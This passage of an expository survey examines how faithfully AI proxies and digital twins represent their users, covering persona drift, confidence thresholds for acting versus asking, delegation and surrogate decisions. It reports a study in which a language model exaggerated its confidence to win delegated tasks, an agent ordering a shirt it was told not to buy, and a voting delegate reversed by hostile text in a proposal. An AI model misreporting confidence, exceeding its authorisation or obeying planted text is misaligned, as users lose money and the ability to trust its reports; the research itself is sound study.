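The four answers lie 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from the overall average of 50, so their variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125. The averages for the two profiles each lie 5 points from 50, so the profile accounts for 5² = 25 of the variance. The averages for the two models each lie 10 points from 50, so the model accounts for the other 10² = 100. The user's share is therefore 25 / 125, or 20 per cent, and the model's is 80 per cent. Kate would change her assistant's answer more by switching to the other model than by adopting Nate's attitudes.

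Suppose Model 2 had answered 65 for Kate and 55 for Nate. The profile averages would both be 50, so the profile's own share would be zero. The model's share would still be 80 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent would be an interaction, meaning that the profile's effect depends on which model reads it. The tester should run every combination of model and profile several times, because some of the variation will be random.

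These shares depend on which users and models the tester picks. If Nate's answer were 32 instead of 70, the user's share would be tiny even for two excellent models. The slope doesn't have this weakness, because it accounts for how much the users really differ. In the first grid, the slope is 10 / 40 = 0.25 for both models.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They simulated a social network of AI agents, rotated different models through the same personas, and counted the comments on each agent's posts.

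| Models in the network | Variation due to the model, per cent | Variation due to the persona, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 31.7 | 5.6 |

The model also clearly affected style. A classifier could use an agent's words to identify its model 92 per cent of the time and its persona 33 per cent of the time. But popularity in a simulated network differs from a choice made for a user, so these shares are little guide to how often a proxy would choose wrongly.

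Ahn and colleagues' test of digital twins comes closer to that question. When they gave five models the same full profiles, de-meaned R² ranged from 2.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 4.4 per cent for GPT-4.1. With an empty profile, it was 0.6 per cent. So the small match depended on the profile, but the choice of model could halve it.

### Simulated customers

The model default can also suit some groups of people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, provide evidence of this, although they study simulated customers and not proxies for particular people. Developers often test a customer service agent by having a second language model play the customer. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent for 115 shopping tasks, such as returning an order, and changed only the model that played the customer:

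| Model playing the customer | Tasks completed, per cent |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 |

The agent was the same throughout, so the spread of nearly 9 points came from the customers. The results also varied across three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.5 points.

The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated the average gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with real ones. Among Americans, the gap was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for the first group and 39.4 per cent for the second. Among people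 over 55, the two groups' completion rates differed by almost 19 points.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Average gap from simulated customers, points | Tasks completed, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Part of the gap in every group is probably an artefact, because the researchers defined the hardest tasks as those the agent had failed five times out of five with a simulated customer. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, so any new set of customers would have done better. This can't explain the difference between dialects, since every group had the same 18 tasks.

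The experiment shows that an unadjusted model resembles some customers more than others. It doesn't show how well a model can imitate a particular Kenyan or a particular speaker of African American Vernacular English, because the simulated customers did not receive the participants' profiles. The model also used polite words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39 per cent of its turns, compared with 20 per cent for people. If a proxy's slope is low, users in the groups furthest from the model's default will get the least accurate proxies.

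### Removing demographic facts

Deleting Kate's age, sex and occupation to test whether her assistant relies on them can give a misleading answer. Suchecki and Florès (2026) show why in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the attributes of 14,000 real people from 28 European countries, including their country and personal values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions for each person.

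When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took over on 13 of the 15 questions. When they withheld the top three, about half of the variation that had come from the profile disappeared. A small change after a deletion therefore doesn't prove the deleted fact was unimportant. If the tester removes "nurse" from Kate's profile, the assistant may rely on her night shifts instead.

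The same experiment shows that an assistant can respond strongly to a profile without closely matching the person. The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched individuals, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same attributes. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the profile accounted for 62 per cent of the variation with Gemini and 47 per cent with GPT-5-mini, compared with 19 per cent for real people. The profile therefore moved the models' answers roughly 1.8 and 1.6 times as far as it moved people's, based on the square roots of the ratios. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. A proxy with this fault would exaggerate the typical views of nurses when answering for a nurse.

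Swapping a fact is often more informative than deleting it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) changed one fact at a time in the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had 37 models fill in a questionnaire about work. Changing the person's role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between such groups. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

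These are good results for a simulation of groups. But the human figures compare different people, so they don't show how much one person would change after a promotion. The sample of 263 employees was also too small to detect most minor differences.

To test a proxy, the tester should keep everything Kate has said about risk but change her description from a 34-year-old nurse to, say, a 60-year-old builder. The proxy's answers on matters she has discussed should stay almost the same. If they move towards those of a typical builder, the proxy is putting assumptions about her group ahead of what she has said. Some movement is acceptable on subjects she has never mentioned.

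### Drift during a conversation

A proxy may start with the right profile and lose it during a conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of confounding, in which a hidden difference between two groups distorts a comparison. In its example, two AI health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language, so the model simulating the man may start to play a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, and the model may play someone less active. If the second man is happier with his coach, the cause may be this difference between the men rather than the quality of the coaching.

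To detect this, the researchers asked about things that a conversation should not change, such as race, citizenship and political party. In one experiment, two copies of the same simulated user discussed a book, one with an agent that praised it and the other with an agent that criticised it. They compared the two sets of answers by adding up the differences between them and halving the total.

Suppose that, after hearing praise, the user claims to be a Democrat in 60 runs out of 100 and a Republican in 40. After criticism, the numbers are 45 and 55. The drift is

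½ × (|60 − 45| + |40 − 55|) = 15 percentage points

Chance alone produces some difference, so a tester also needs to compare two sets of identical conversations.

Before any correction, the six models generally drifted substantially, though the two smallest and oldest hardly did when the conversation was about films. Adding facts to the profile often reduced the drift, but in a survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status increased it in several models. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it, and the measured effect of the conversation became more stable. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved little or not at all in the conversations about books and films.

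The simulated users began with only an age and a sex, so a proxy with a two-hour interview has less room to drift. The model also invented the additional facts, whereas a real proxy should get them from its user. A developer can still use the test. The tester has Kate's assistant talk to a pushy salesman in one run and a patient one in another, and after each run asks the assistant how Kate feels about risk. The assistant may have learned about the product, but neither salesman should have changed its account of Kate.

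### Text written by other people

Some of what a proxy reads comes from people who want a particular result. The political scientist Andy Hall tested how this affects a proxy in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He used Claude Opus 4.5 to write an overview of his views on how companies should be run, and built a delegate that advised him how to vote as a shareholder. On a controversial proposal about Microsoft's AI systems, it recommended the vote he would have cast, for the reasons he would have given. He then found that a proposal's author could reverse the delegate's recommendation by adding text.

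He also built an adviser that followed the principles of ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. Its recommendations matched the firm's on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals, but small changes in the wording of its instructions noticeably changed the rate of agreement. Added text also changed its recommendation on one proposal, but it was much harder to sway than a model without the firm's principles, so detailed instructions may give some protection against such text.

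Hall concludes that voters should treat such a system as one adviser among several and not let it vote unsupervised. He would like developers to warn users when a small change in a proposal's wording would reverse the advice. His tests were informal and involved few proposals, so they can't show how often a delegate would fail. But even one reversal shows that a delegate can agree with its user on most ordinary texts and still be unsafe with hostile ones.

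### Edited profiles and real changes of mind

Most of these experiments change only the description of a person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* warns that such an edit can alter several things at once. Telling a model that someone is 65 may also suggest retirement, poorer health and a different income. Similarly, changing "avoids risks" to "enjoys risks" in Kate's profile might make the model treat her as younger or richer. The tester would then credit her attitude to risk with an effect that came partly from those assumptions.

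An edit to the interview can also be too narrow. If one line says that Kate enjoys risks but the rest describes a cautious woman, an assistant that becomes only somewhat more willing to take risks for her may be weighing the evidence sensibly. A real change of mind usually comes with a reason and affects related opinions. After a successful evening at Restaurant A, Kate might become bolder about restaurants but not about flights, and she could explain why.

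Editing the profile also skips the step of measuring the user. Suppose Kate really moves from 30 to 70, but a new interview records a change only from 40 to 60. The profile has followed half of her change. If the assistant then moves from 45 to 55, it has followed half of the profile's change, and the slope for the whole process is

(20 / 40) × (10 / 20) = 0.25

A tester who edited the profile directly would find a slope of 0.5 and miss half of the problem.

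Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can supply real changes in their answers. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that long-running panels record how people's values, opinions and behaviour develop. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a Dutch panel to build profiles from people's earlier answers and test them on later ones. To measure the slope, a researcher would also need to build a second profile from each person's later answers to other questions, and check whether the assistant's answers changed when the person's did.

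Telling the model about recent events may not be enough to make it more accurate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used a survey repeated during the COVID-19 pandemic and added dates and news of recent events to the prompts. Accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point for three of the four models.

A shorter experiment could use the design of a study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, in which 1,001 people rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument for the opposite side and rated their support again. Their digital twins did the same. Dividing each twin's change in rating by its owner's would give a response slope based on people who had actually reconsidered.

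Small changes make that calculation unreliable. If Kate moves from 30 to 32 only because she was distracted, and her twin moves by 6, the resulting slope of 3 is meaningless. The researcher should estimate one slope from many people, or select people whose change is large and still there a week later. A real change is also harder to interpret than an edit, because the researcher doesn't control what else changed in the person's life. Kate should form her new opinion without the assistant's help, or the slope may partly measure the assistant's influence on her.

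## When the assistant should answer and when it should ask

Even an assistant that has passed every test on restaurants will sometimes be unsure what Kate would want. It can act on its best guess or interrupt her to ask. Asking about everything would save her no work, but a short message could prevent some of the mistakes it would make if it never asked.

### A threshold from the costs

Suppose a right action is worth 1 unit to Kate and a wrong one costs her 4. A question costs her 0.2 in time and attention, after which the assistant takes the right action. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, acting alone is worth on average

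p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

Asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting alone is therefore better when 5p − 4 is more than 0.8, which means when p is above 0.96. With G for the gain from a right action, L for the loss from a wrong one and k for the cost of asking, the general rule is to act alone when

p > 1 − k / (G + L)

A mistake leaves Kate G + L worse off than a right action would, because she misses the gain G and suffers the loss L. At the threshold, the chance of a mistake times this difference equals the burden of asking: 0.04 × 5 = 0.2.

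| Situation | Gain | Loss | Cost of asking | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 96% |
| Booking she can cancel cheaply | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 87% |
| Serious mistake | 1 | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |
| She can answer with one tap | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 99% |
| She is in an important meeting | 1 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

In the meeting, asking is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as leaving the task undone. If the penalty for interrupting were any higher than 1, the assistant should never ask. It should act when its chance of being right is above 80 per cent and otherwise do nothing.

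The rule also assumes that Kate's reply is always right. If she approves requests without reading them properly and is right only 97 per cent of the time, the threshold for an ordinary booking falls from 96 to 93 per cent. Too many questions could lead her into this habit, so a very cautious assistant's questions may prevent fewer mistakes than its developer expects.

### Why stated confidence has to be accurate

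The assistant can only estimate p, and the rule works only if that estimate is well calibrated. Suppose the assistant is 97 per cent sure about each booking in a group but gets only 90 per cent of them right. It will act alone and earn 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 units per booking, when asking would have earned 0.8.

A tester can check this by grouping past decisions by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. High thresholds take many decisions to check. An assistant that is right 96 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 74 decisions in a row right, so the tester needs 74 decisions without a mistake to conclude, at the usual standard of evidence, that the true rate is above 96 per cent. An assistant that books one dinner a week would take almost a year and a half to make that many decisions.

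Confidence calibration isn't enough by itself. Imagine two assistants that are each right about 90 of 100 bookings. One says "90 per cent" every time. The other says "99 per cent" about 80 of the bookings and "54 per cent" about the remaining 20. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 0.99 × 80 + 0.54 × 20 = 90. With a threshold of 96 per cent, the assistant that always says 90 must ask about everything, which is worth 80 units to Kate. The other acts alone on 80 bookings and asks about 20:

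80 × (5 × 0.99 − 4) + 20 × 0.8 = 76 + 16 = 92

The extra 12 units come from its ability to distinguish the decisions it understands from the ones it doesn't.

### A twin that answered only when confident

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a confidence threshold with 88 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The researchers built a digital twin of each worker with GPT-4o. The workers answered 25 demographic questions and three surveys on subjects such as crime, healthcare and terrorism. The twin then predicted its worker's answers to 43 further questions on a seven-point scale. Its confidence was the probability the model gave to the number it chose. If this was above 75 per cent, the twin filled in the answer. Otherwise, it left the question to the worker.

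The workers also answered the questions that the twin had taken, and saw its answer only after giving their own. The researchers kept the twin's unused predictions for the other questions, so they could measure its error on both groups:

| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the twin | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Left to the worker | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
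| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The twin's confidence was somewhat informative, since its error was half a point smaller on confident answers than on the others. Chan and colleagues compared only these two groups and reported no correlation across individual answers, so we don't know how strongly confidence is related to error within each group.

The twin was also overconfident. If its confidence had been accurate, it would have given exactly the worker's answer to about 89 per cent of the questions it answered. Even if the remaining 11.2 per cent had all been wrong by 6 points, the largest possible error on the scale, the average error would have been about 0.67. It was actually 0.97. A developer could correct for this by recording how often the twin is right at each level of confidence and using that record in place of the twin's own confidence figure.

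The twin may also have been confident mainly about questions on which most people agree. The average human answer would then also have been more accurate on those questions, and the smaller error would be little evidence of how well the twin represented each worker. Chan and colleagues didn't compare the twins with the average answer, so their results can't rule this out.

The researchers chose the threshold of 75 per cent to balance accuracy against the number of questions the twin could answer. Under the formula, that threshold suits a case in which asking is a quarter as bad as making a mistake. A quarter seems high for a survey question, which takes a few seconds to answer, especially as much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the researcher who pays for the survey. Only 5.7 per cent of the workers would fully trust a twin to make decisions for them, while 42 per cent would trust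 it with some decisions under their oversight, 27.3 per cent only with minor ones, and 25 per cent with none.

### Agents with a reason to sound sure

A poor estimate is an honest mistake that a developer can correct. But an agent that benefits from acting may also misstate an estimate it knows to be accurate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model and an experiment.

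In the model, a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort e and always succeeds, or pay an agent a smaller fee c to do it, which may fail. A success is worth r. She should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (e − c) / r

The rule for delegating has the same form as the rule for asking. If a user values success at 10 and her own effort at 3, and the fee is 1, delegating saves her 2 but risks losing 10, so she should delegate if the assistant's chance of success is above 80 per cent.

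Only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it, and it reports either high or low confidence. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Agents differ in ability, and some are honest while others say whatever earns them most. The user can't see how able or honest her agent is. She learns only from the results of tasks she delegates, so when she turns an agent down, she learns nothing about its work.

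Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone) in a two-round game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. An agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, fail, and keep its reputation.

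How much an agent exaggerates depends on what a failure would cost it. If its reputation would survive one, it claims high confidence every time. If a single failure would lose it the next job, it has to compare two fees. Suppose it has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at a hard task, and gives the present fee a weight of δ and the next one a weight of 1 − δ. A bluff earns the present fee for certain and loses the next one with a probability of 0.85. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if

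δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means if δ is above 0.46. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks. Understating confidence is possible too, but only when the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

In the experiment, a language model played the agent and a formula stood in for the user. The researchers told the model its true chance of success and tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee. The model reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In cases where the theory predicts a report of high confidence on every hard task, the model gave one on 71.6 per cent of them, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

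The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let it judge its own chances:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy, percentage points | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, percentage points | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90 per cent or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

With the costs of an ordinary booking, acting on every report of 90 per cent or more would earn 5 × 0.868 − 4 = 0.34 units per decision without the incentive. With the incentive, it would earn 5 × 0.74 − 4 = −0.3 units, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking would earn 0.8 units in both cases.

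Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took the model's exaggerated reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29 per cent of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because the reports no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

The experiment told the model about its fees and represented users as formulas, so the 56 per cent can't be taken as a rate for ordinary assistants. But the incentive is realistic, because a company that earns money whenever its assistant completes a purchase has a reason to prefer one that rarely asks. Arghal and colleagues also note that training models on human approval can produce deceptive behaviour that nobody designed.

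The agent in the game can hide its weaknesses by staying quiet about them, but a proxy's developer can remove that advantage. Before the assistant asks Kate anything, it can record its own guess and its confidence, and the software can compare them with her reply. Kate can also review a random sample of the decisions the assistant made alone. Her threshold is then based on a record of both the decisions it asked about and the ones it didn't.

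### Delegating to an agent with different values

So far, a mistake has meant a wrong guess about what the user wants, but an assistant's own goals may also differ slightly from the user's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it makes sense to delegate to such an agent. People often do, for example when they hire a financial adviser who wants fees they would rather not pay. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and its reach, the range of options and situations open to it.

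Broad delegation requires the user to be willing to hand over any decision. If the agent shares her values, she needs what the paper calls total trust: whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect the same. If their values may differ, she must also come to agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants. The proof needs technical assumptions, but the main reason is that broad delegation includes the choice between any two actions. If she and the agent would still disagree about two of them, she would do better to make that choice herself.

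Narrow delegation requires much less, as an example from the paper shows. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she would always open it. Bob can first look into another box and learn one value that hers doesn't contain. But he overvalues opening by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability.

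| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | 1.92 |

Bob's information would raise Alice's average payoff by 0.33, but his different values would lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If he overvalued opening by only 0.9, she should delegate. Depending on what he saw in the other box, hers would be worth 5.5, 1.5 or −1 on average, and adding 0.9 doesn't change which of these are positive, so he would make exactly the choices she would want. But the same difference in values would matter over a wider range of decisions. She shouldn't let him decide about all boxes, because he would open one worth −0.5.

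Herrmann and colleagues give another example in which Bob has a different attitude to risk. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice pays him $50. They conclude that she should delegate, but their figures don't support this. Even if she pays only when he opens the box, delegating loses her about $2 on average, while leaving it shut costs nothing. Their general point still holds, because with a fee of $45 she would gain slightly by delegating.

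Reach can matter more than either information or values. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five. If each faces one of their boxes at random, she gets 0.67 on average and he gets 1.9, so she could pay him up to 1.2 and still gain. An assistant that can check every restaurant in the city has a similar advantage over Kate. Reach can also do harm, since an agent that negotiates with strangers may get her into disputes she would never have faced.

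On this account, delegation is good if it gets good results. That is the standard for a tool, but a proxy should also defer to its user. Both standards are reasons for a developer to start with one kind of decision and add others only after testing them.

### When the user can't be asked

Some decisions have to be made when the person they affect can't be asked. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a husband, wife or adult child, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates did no better when patients had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

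The patient preference predictor, the statistical tool that Sharadin criticised for relying on group evidence, is one response to this problem. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose instead to fine-tune a language model on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions. This directly addresses Sharadin's criticism, because the evidence comes from the patient herself. They argue that the model could predict an individual's preferences more accurately than a tool based on group data, and that its predictions would better reflect her own values and reasons.

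The proposal is an argument that such a tool is feasible and desirable, but the tool's accuracy still needs to be tested with patients. The results for digital twins are a reason to doubt that it would be accurate. Even long profiles helped little with unfamiliar questions, and few people have written much about ventilators or feeding tubes. Twins also accepted a vaccine that many of the people they modelled refused. A predictor with the same fault would consent to treatment for many patients who would have refused it. To be useful, the tool would have to beat both the surrogates' 68 per cent and a guess based on what most patients in the same condition want.

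A deeper objection is that the records show what a person said and did, including things she wished she hadn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a person's desires from her second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. A patient's messages might show that she put off medical appointments for years out of fear, even though she wanted to be braver. A model that learned the fear could refuse an operation in her name. Defenders can reply that a relative may make the same mistake, and that a person who expects to need the tool could review and correct its predictions in advance.

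Illness or injury can also change what people want. A healthy woman may write that she could never live with a serious disability, then find after an accident that her life is still worth living. Both her old statement and a model's prediction from her records can therefore be wrong about what she wants now. The model's confidence should fall as her situation moves away from anything in those records.

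A model that predicts a patient's choices about dying also raises concerns about privacy and the role of the family. Its predictions would be valuable to an insurer, and the patient may not want her children to read what it has learned from her messages. Relatives may feel that a machine has taken their place, or may follow it without thinking because it relieves them of a terrible responsibility. Defenders can address the privacy concern by requiring the patient's consent while she is well. They can address the concern about family by giving the prediction to the surrogate as only one piece of evidence, though a hesitant son may find it hard to treat a figure of 90 per cent that way.

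When asking is impossible, the decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose another week of unwanted treatment would do a patient 1 unit of harm, and ending treatment she wanted would do 9. If p is the probability that she would refuse treatment, the expected harm is p from continuing and 9 × (1 − p) from stopping. Stopping is better only when p is above 90 per cent, which a predictor that is right 68 per cent of the time can rarely justify. But a patient who dreaded being kept alive by machines might have rated the harm of the extra week at 6. The threshold would then be 9 / (9 + 6), or 60 per cent, so somebody also has to predict how the patient would weigh the two mistakes.

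### A prediction isn't permission

Suppose Kate's brother knows almost for certain that she would sell her old car for £5,000. That is evidence of what she would choose, but he still needs her permission to sell it, because she may want to make the decision herself and the buyer needs to know that the seller has the right to sell. Similarly, a surrogate's authority to decide for a patient comes from the law or from the patient's own appointment, and an algorithm wouldn't gain that authority by predicting the patient's choices better.

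An assistant should therefore check that it has permission to act before it applies the confidence threshold. The threshold helps it choose between acting and asking when Kate has authorised both. If she has told it not to buy anything, it shouldn't order her a shirt, even if it is 99.9 per cent sure she would like it.

An article in Stuff uses a case like this to show how hard permission can be to prove. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The shop has a record of the order from her account, the agent's provider has a record of her instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge with the task. The agent may have used an access token (a digital pass to her account) that she approved weeks earlier. The shop can see that the token is valid,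 but not that today's instruction forbids a purchase. The article proposes that the provider sign a record of the task and its limits, and that the shop check this record before accepting the order.

A bill in the United States Senate would make express permission part of the legal definition of such agents. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform (one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers) on her behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Stuff's description of the introduced bill includes the same four conditions.

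The definition doesn't require an agent to resemble its user, but the draft's list of duties comes closer by forbidding an agent to manage her affairs in a way inconsistent with her "directions or reasonable expectations". The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that she can see, and get her specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. A user cannot waive these duties, even by agreeing to a company's terms of service.

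The "reasonable expectations" rule could be hard to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than she expected. A well-calibrated assistant would have recognized that it was unsure about the price and asked her. An assistant that hid its doubt to complete the booking would have followed her words but arguably still broken the rule.

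The bill is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As Davis Wright Tremaine point out, the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent acts without authority. According to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, some American financial institutions are holding customers liable if they let agents into their accounts. The article also reports that the Treasury nominee declined to tell senators who should be responsible for an unauthorised transfer.

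How often a proxy should ask depends partly on who bears the loss when it makes a mistake. If the bank refunds mistaken payments, a wrong transfer might cost Kate 4 units, and her assistant could act alone above 96 per cent confidence. If she bears the whole loss and it costs her 40 units, the threshold rises to 1 − 0.2 / 41, or about 99.5 per cent. A tester would need about 600 correct transfers in a row to show that the assistant met that threshold, so the assistant should ask before making payments of any size.

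## Assistants that bargain, deliberate and vote for their users

An assistant that haggles over a price can't stop to ask about every counteroffer, so its user influences it mainly through the instructions she gives beforehand. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested how much an agent's bargaining reflects the user who instructed it. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with other participants' agents over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between left both better off.

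Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that sold the car and another for an agent that bought it. Participants could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting the final versions. Their bonus was the average of their two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. If Kate's agents sold for $20,500 and bought for $19,500, each would gain $2,500 and she would receive $2.50. She would receive $2.00 if her agents always split the difference, and nothing if they never reached a deal.

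The bonus gave everyone the same goal, but when Imas and colleagues matched the agents with different opponents, the results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. If all the agents had pursued the goal equally well, their results would have differed only by chance, since a language model can bargain differently each time it receives the same instructions. The actual results were also at least as widely spread as in a comparison experiment where people bargained for themselves.

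In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas and colleagues report that participants' gender and personality helped to predict their agents' results. Nobody had given the agents this information, so the traits can only have affected the results through the text that participants wrote. Individual characteristics explain about 17 per cent of the variation in results, while embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, explain 63 per cent. If these are embeddings of the instructions, as seems likely, the traits explain only about a quarter as much of the variation as the wording does.

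### Influence without a likeness

Some of the associations with gender and personality were the reverse of those in bargaining between people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that confident people earn $300 more than shy people when they bargain in person, but that their agents earn $150 less than shy people's agents. The response slope is then −150 / 300, or −0.5. The difference between the agents comes from their users but has the wrong sign, so someone who met only the agents would conclude that the shy people were the better bargainers.

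The agents in this experiment therefore meet only some of the conditions on a proxy. Each agent's behaviour depends on evidence about its particular user, and the influence runs from her to the agent. But the behaviour doesn't follow the attitude that the agent is supposed to represent. Everybody wanted as much money as possible, so a faithful agent should have bargained equally hard for everyone, however they wrote.

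Some of the differences between agents may be faithful to their users, because the participants' goals may not really have been identical. A bonus of about two dollars may not persuade someone who dislikes hard bargaining to demand it from an agent, and a cautious person might accept a lower price to avoid ending up with no deal. But this doesn't explain the reversed associations. An agent that expressed its user's own taste for fairness or safety should differ from other agents in the same direction as the user differs from other people.

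*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own objective effectively. This skill is separate from bargaining well and from knowing what one wants. A good negotiator may rely on reading faces, for example, and never put her method into words. Machine fluency varied a lot between participants, and their individual traits predicted it. Imas and colleagues expect it to become a new source of inequality, because two people with the same goal and the same software can get very different prices.

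The economists also compare a prompt to a contract that can't cover every situation. When a human agent has an incomplete contract, the employer can fill the gaps with incentives, such as a commission on each sale. Commissions don't motivate a language model, and its own objectives are hard to inspect. Imas and colleagues call the resulting danger "specification hazard". If Kate doesn't tell the model what to do when the seller threatens to walk away, it follows its default behavior.

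### The model or the instructions?

Users can also write effective instructions for the wrong strategy. In February 2025, participants from around the world entered agents in an online negotiation contest. An article from MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. A user who thinks machines respond only to toughness may therefore give her agent instructions that worsen its results.

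In Project Deal, by contrast, the bargaining style users requested had little effect on the price, though the amount they said they wanted for an item did affect it. Anthropic ran this office market four times with the same employees and belongings, and only one run led to real exchanges. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more items or pay significantly less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference disappeared after Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews.

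The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sellers with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in three. A user who sees only her own deals can't know what a better agent would have obtained, so her satisfaction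 is weak evidence that her agent served her well.

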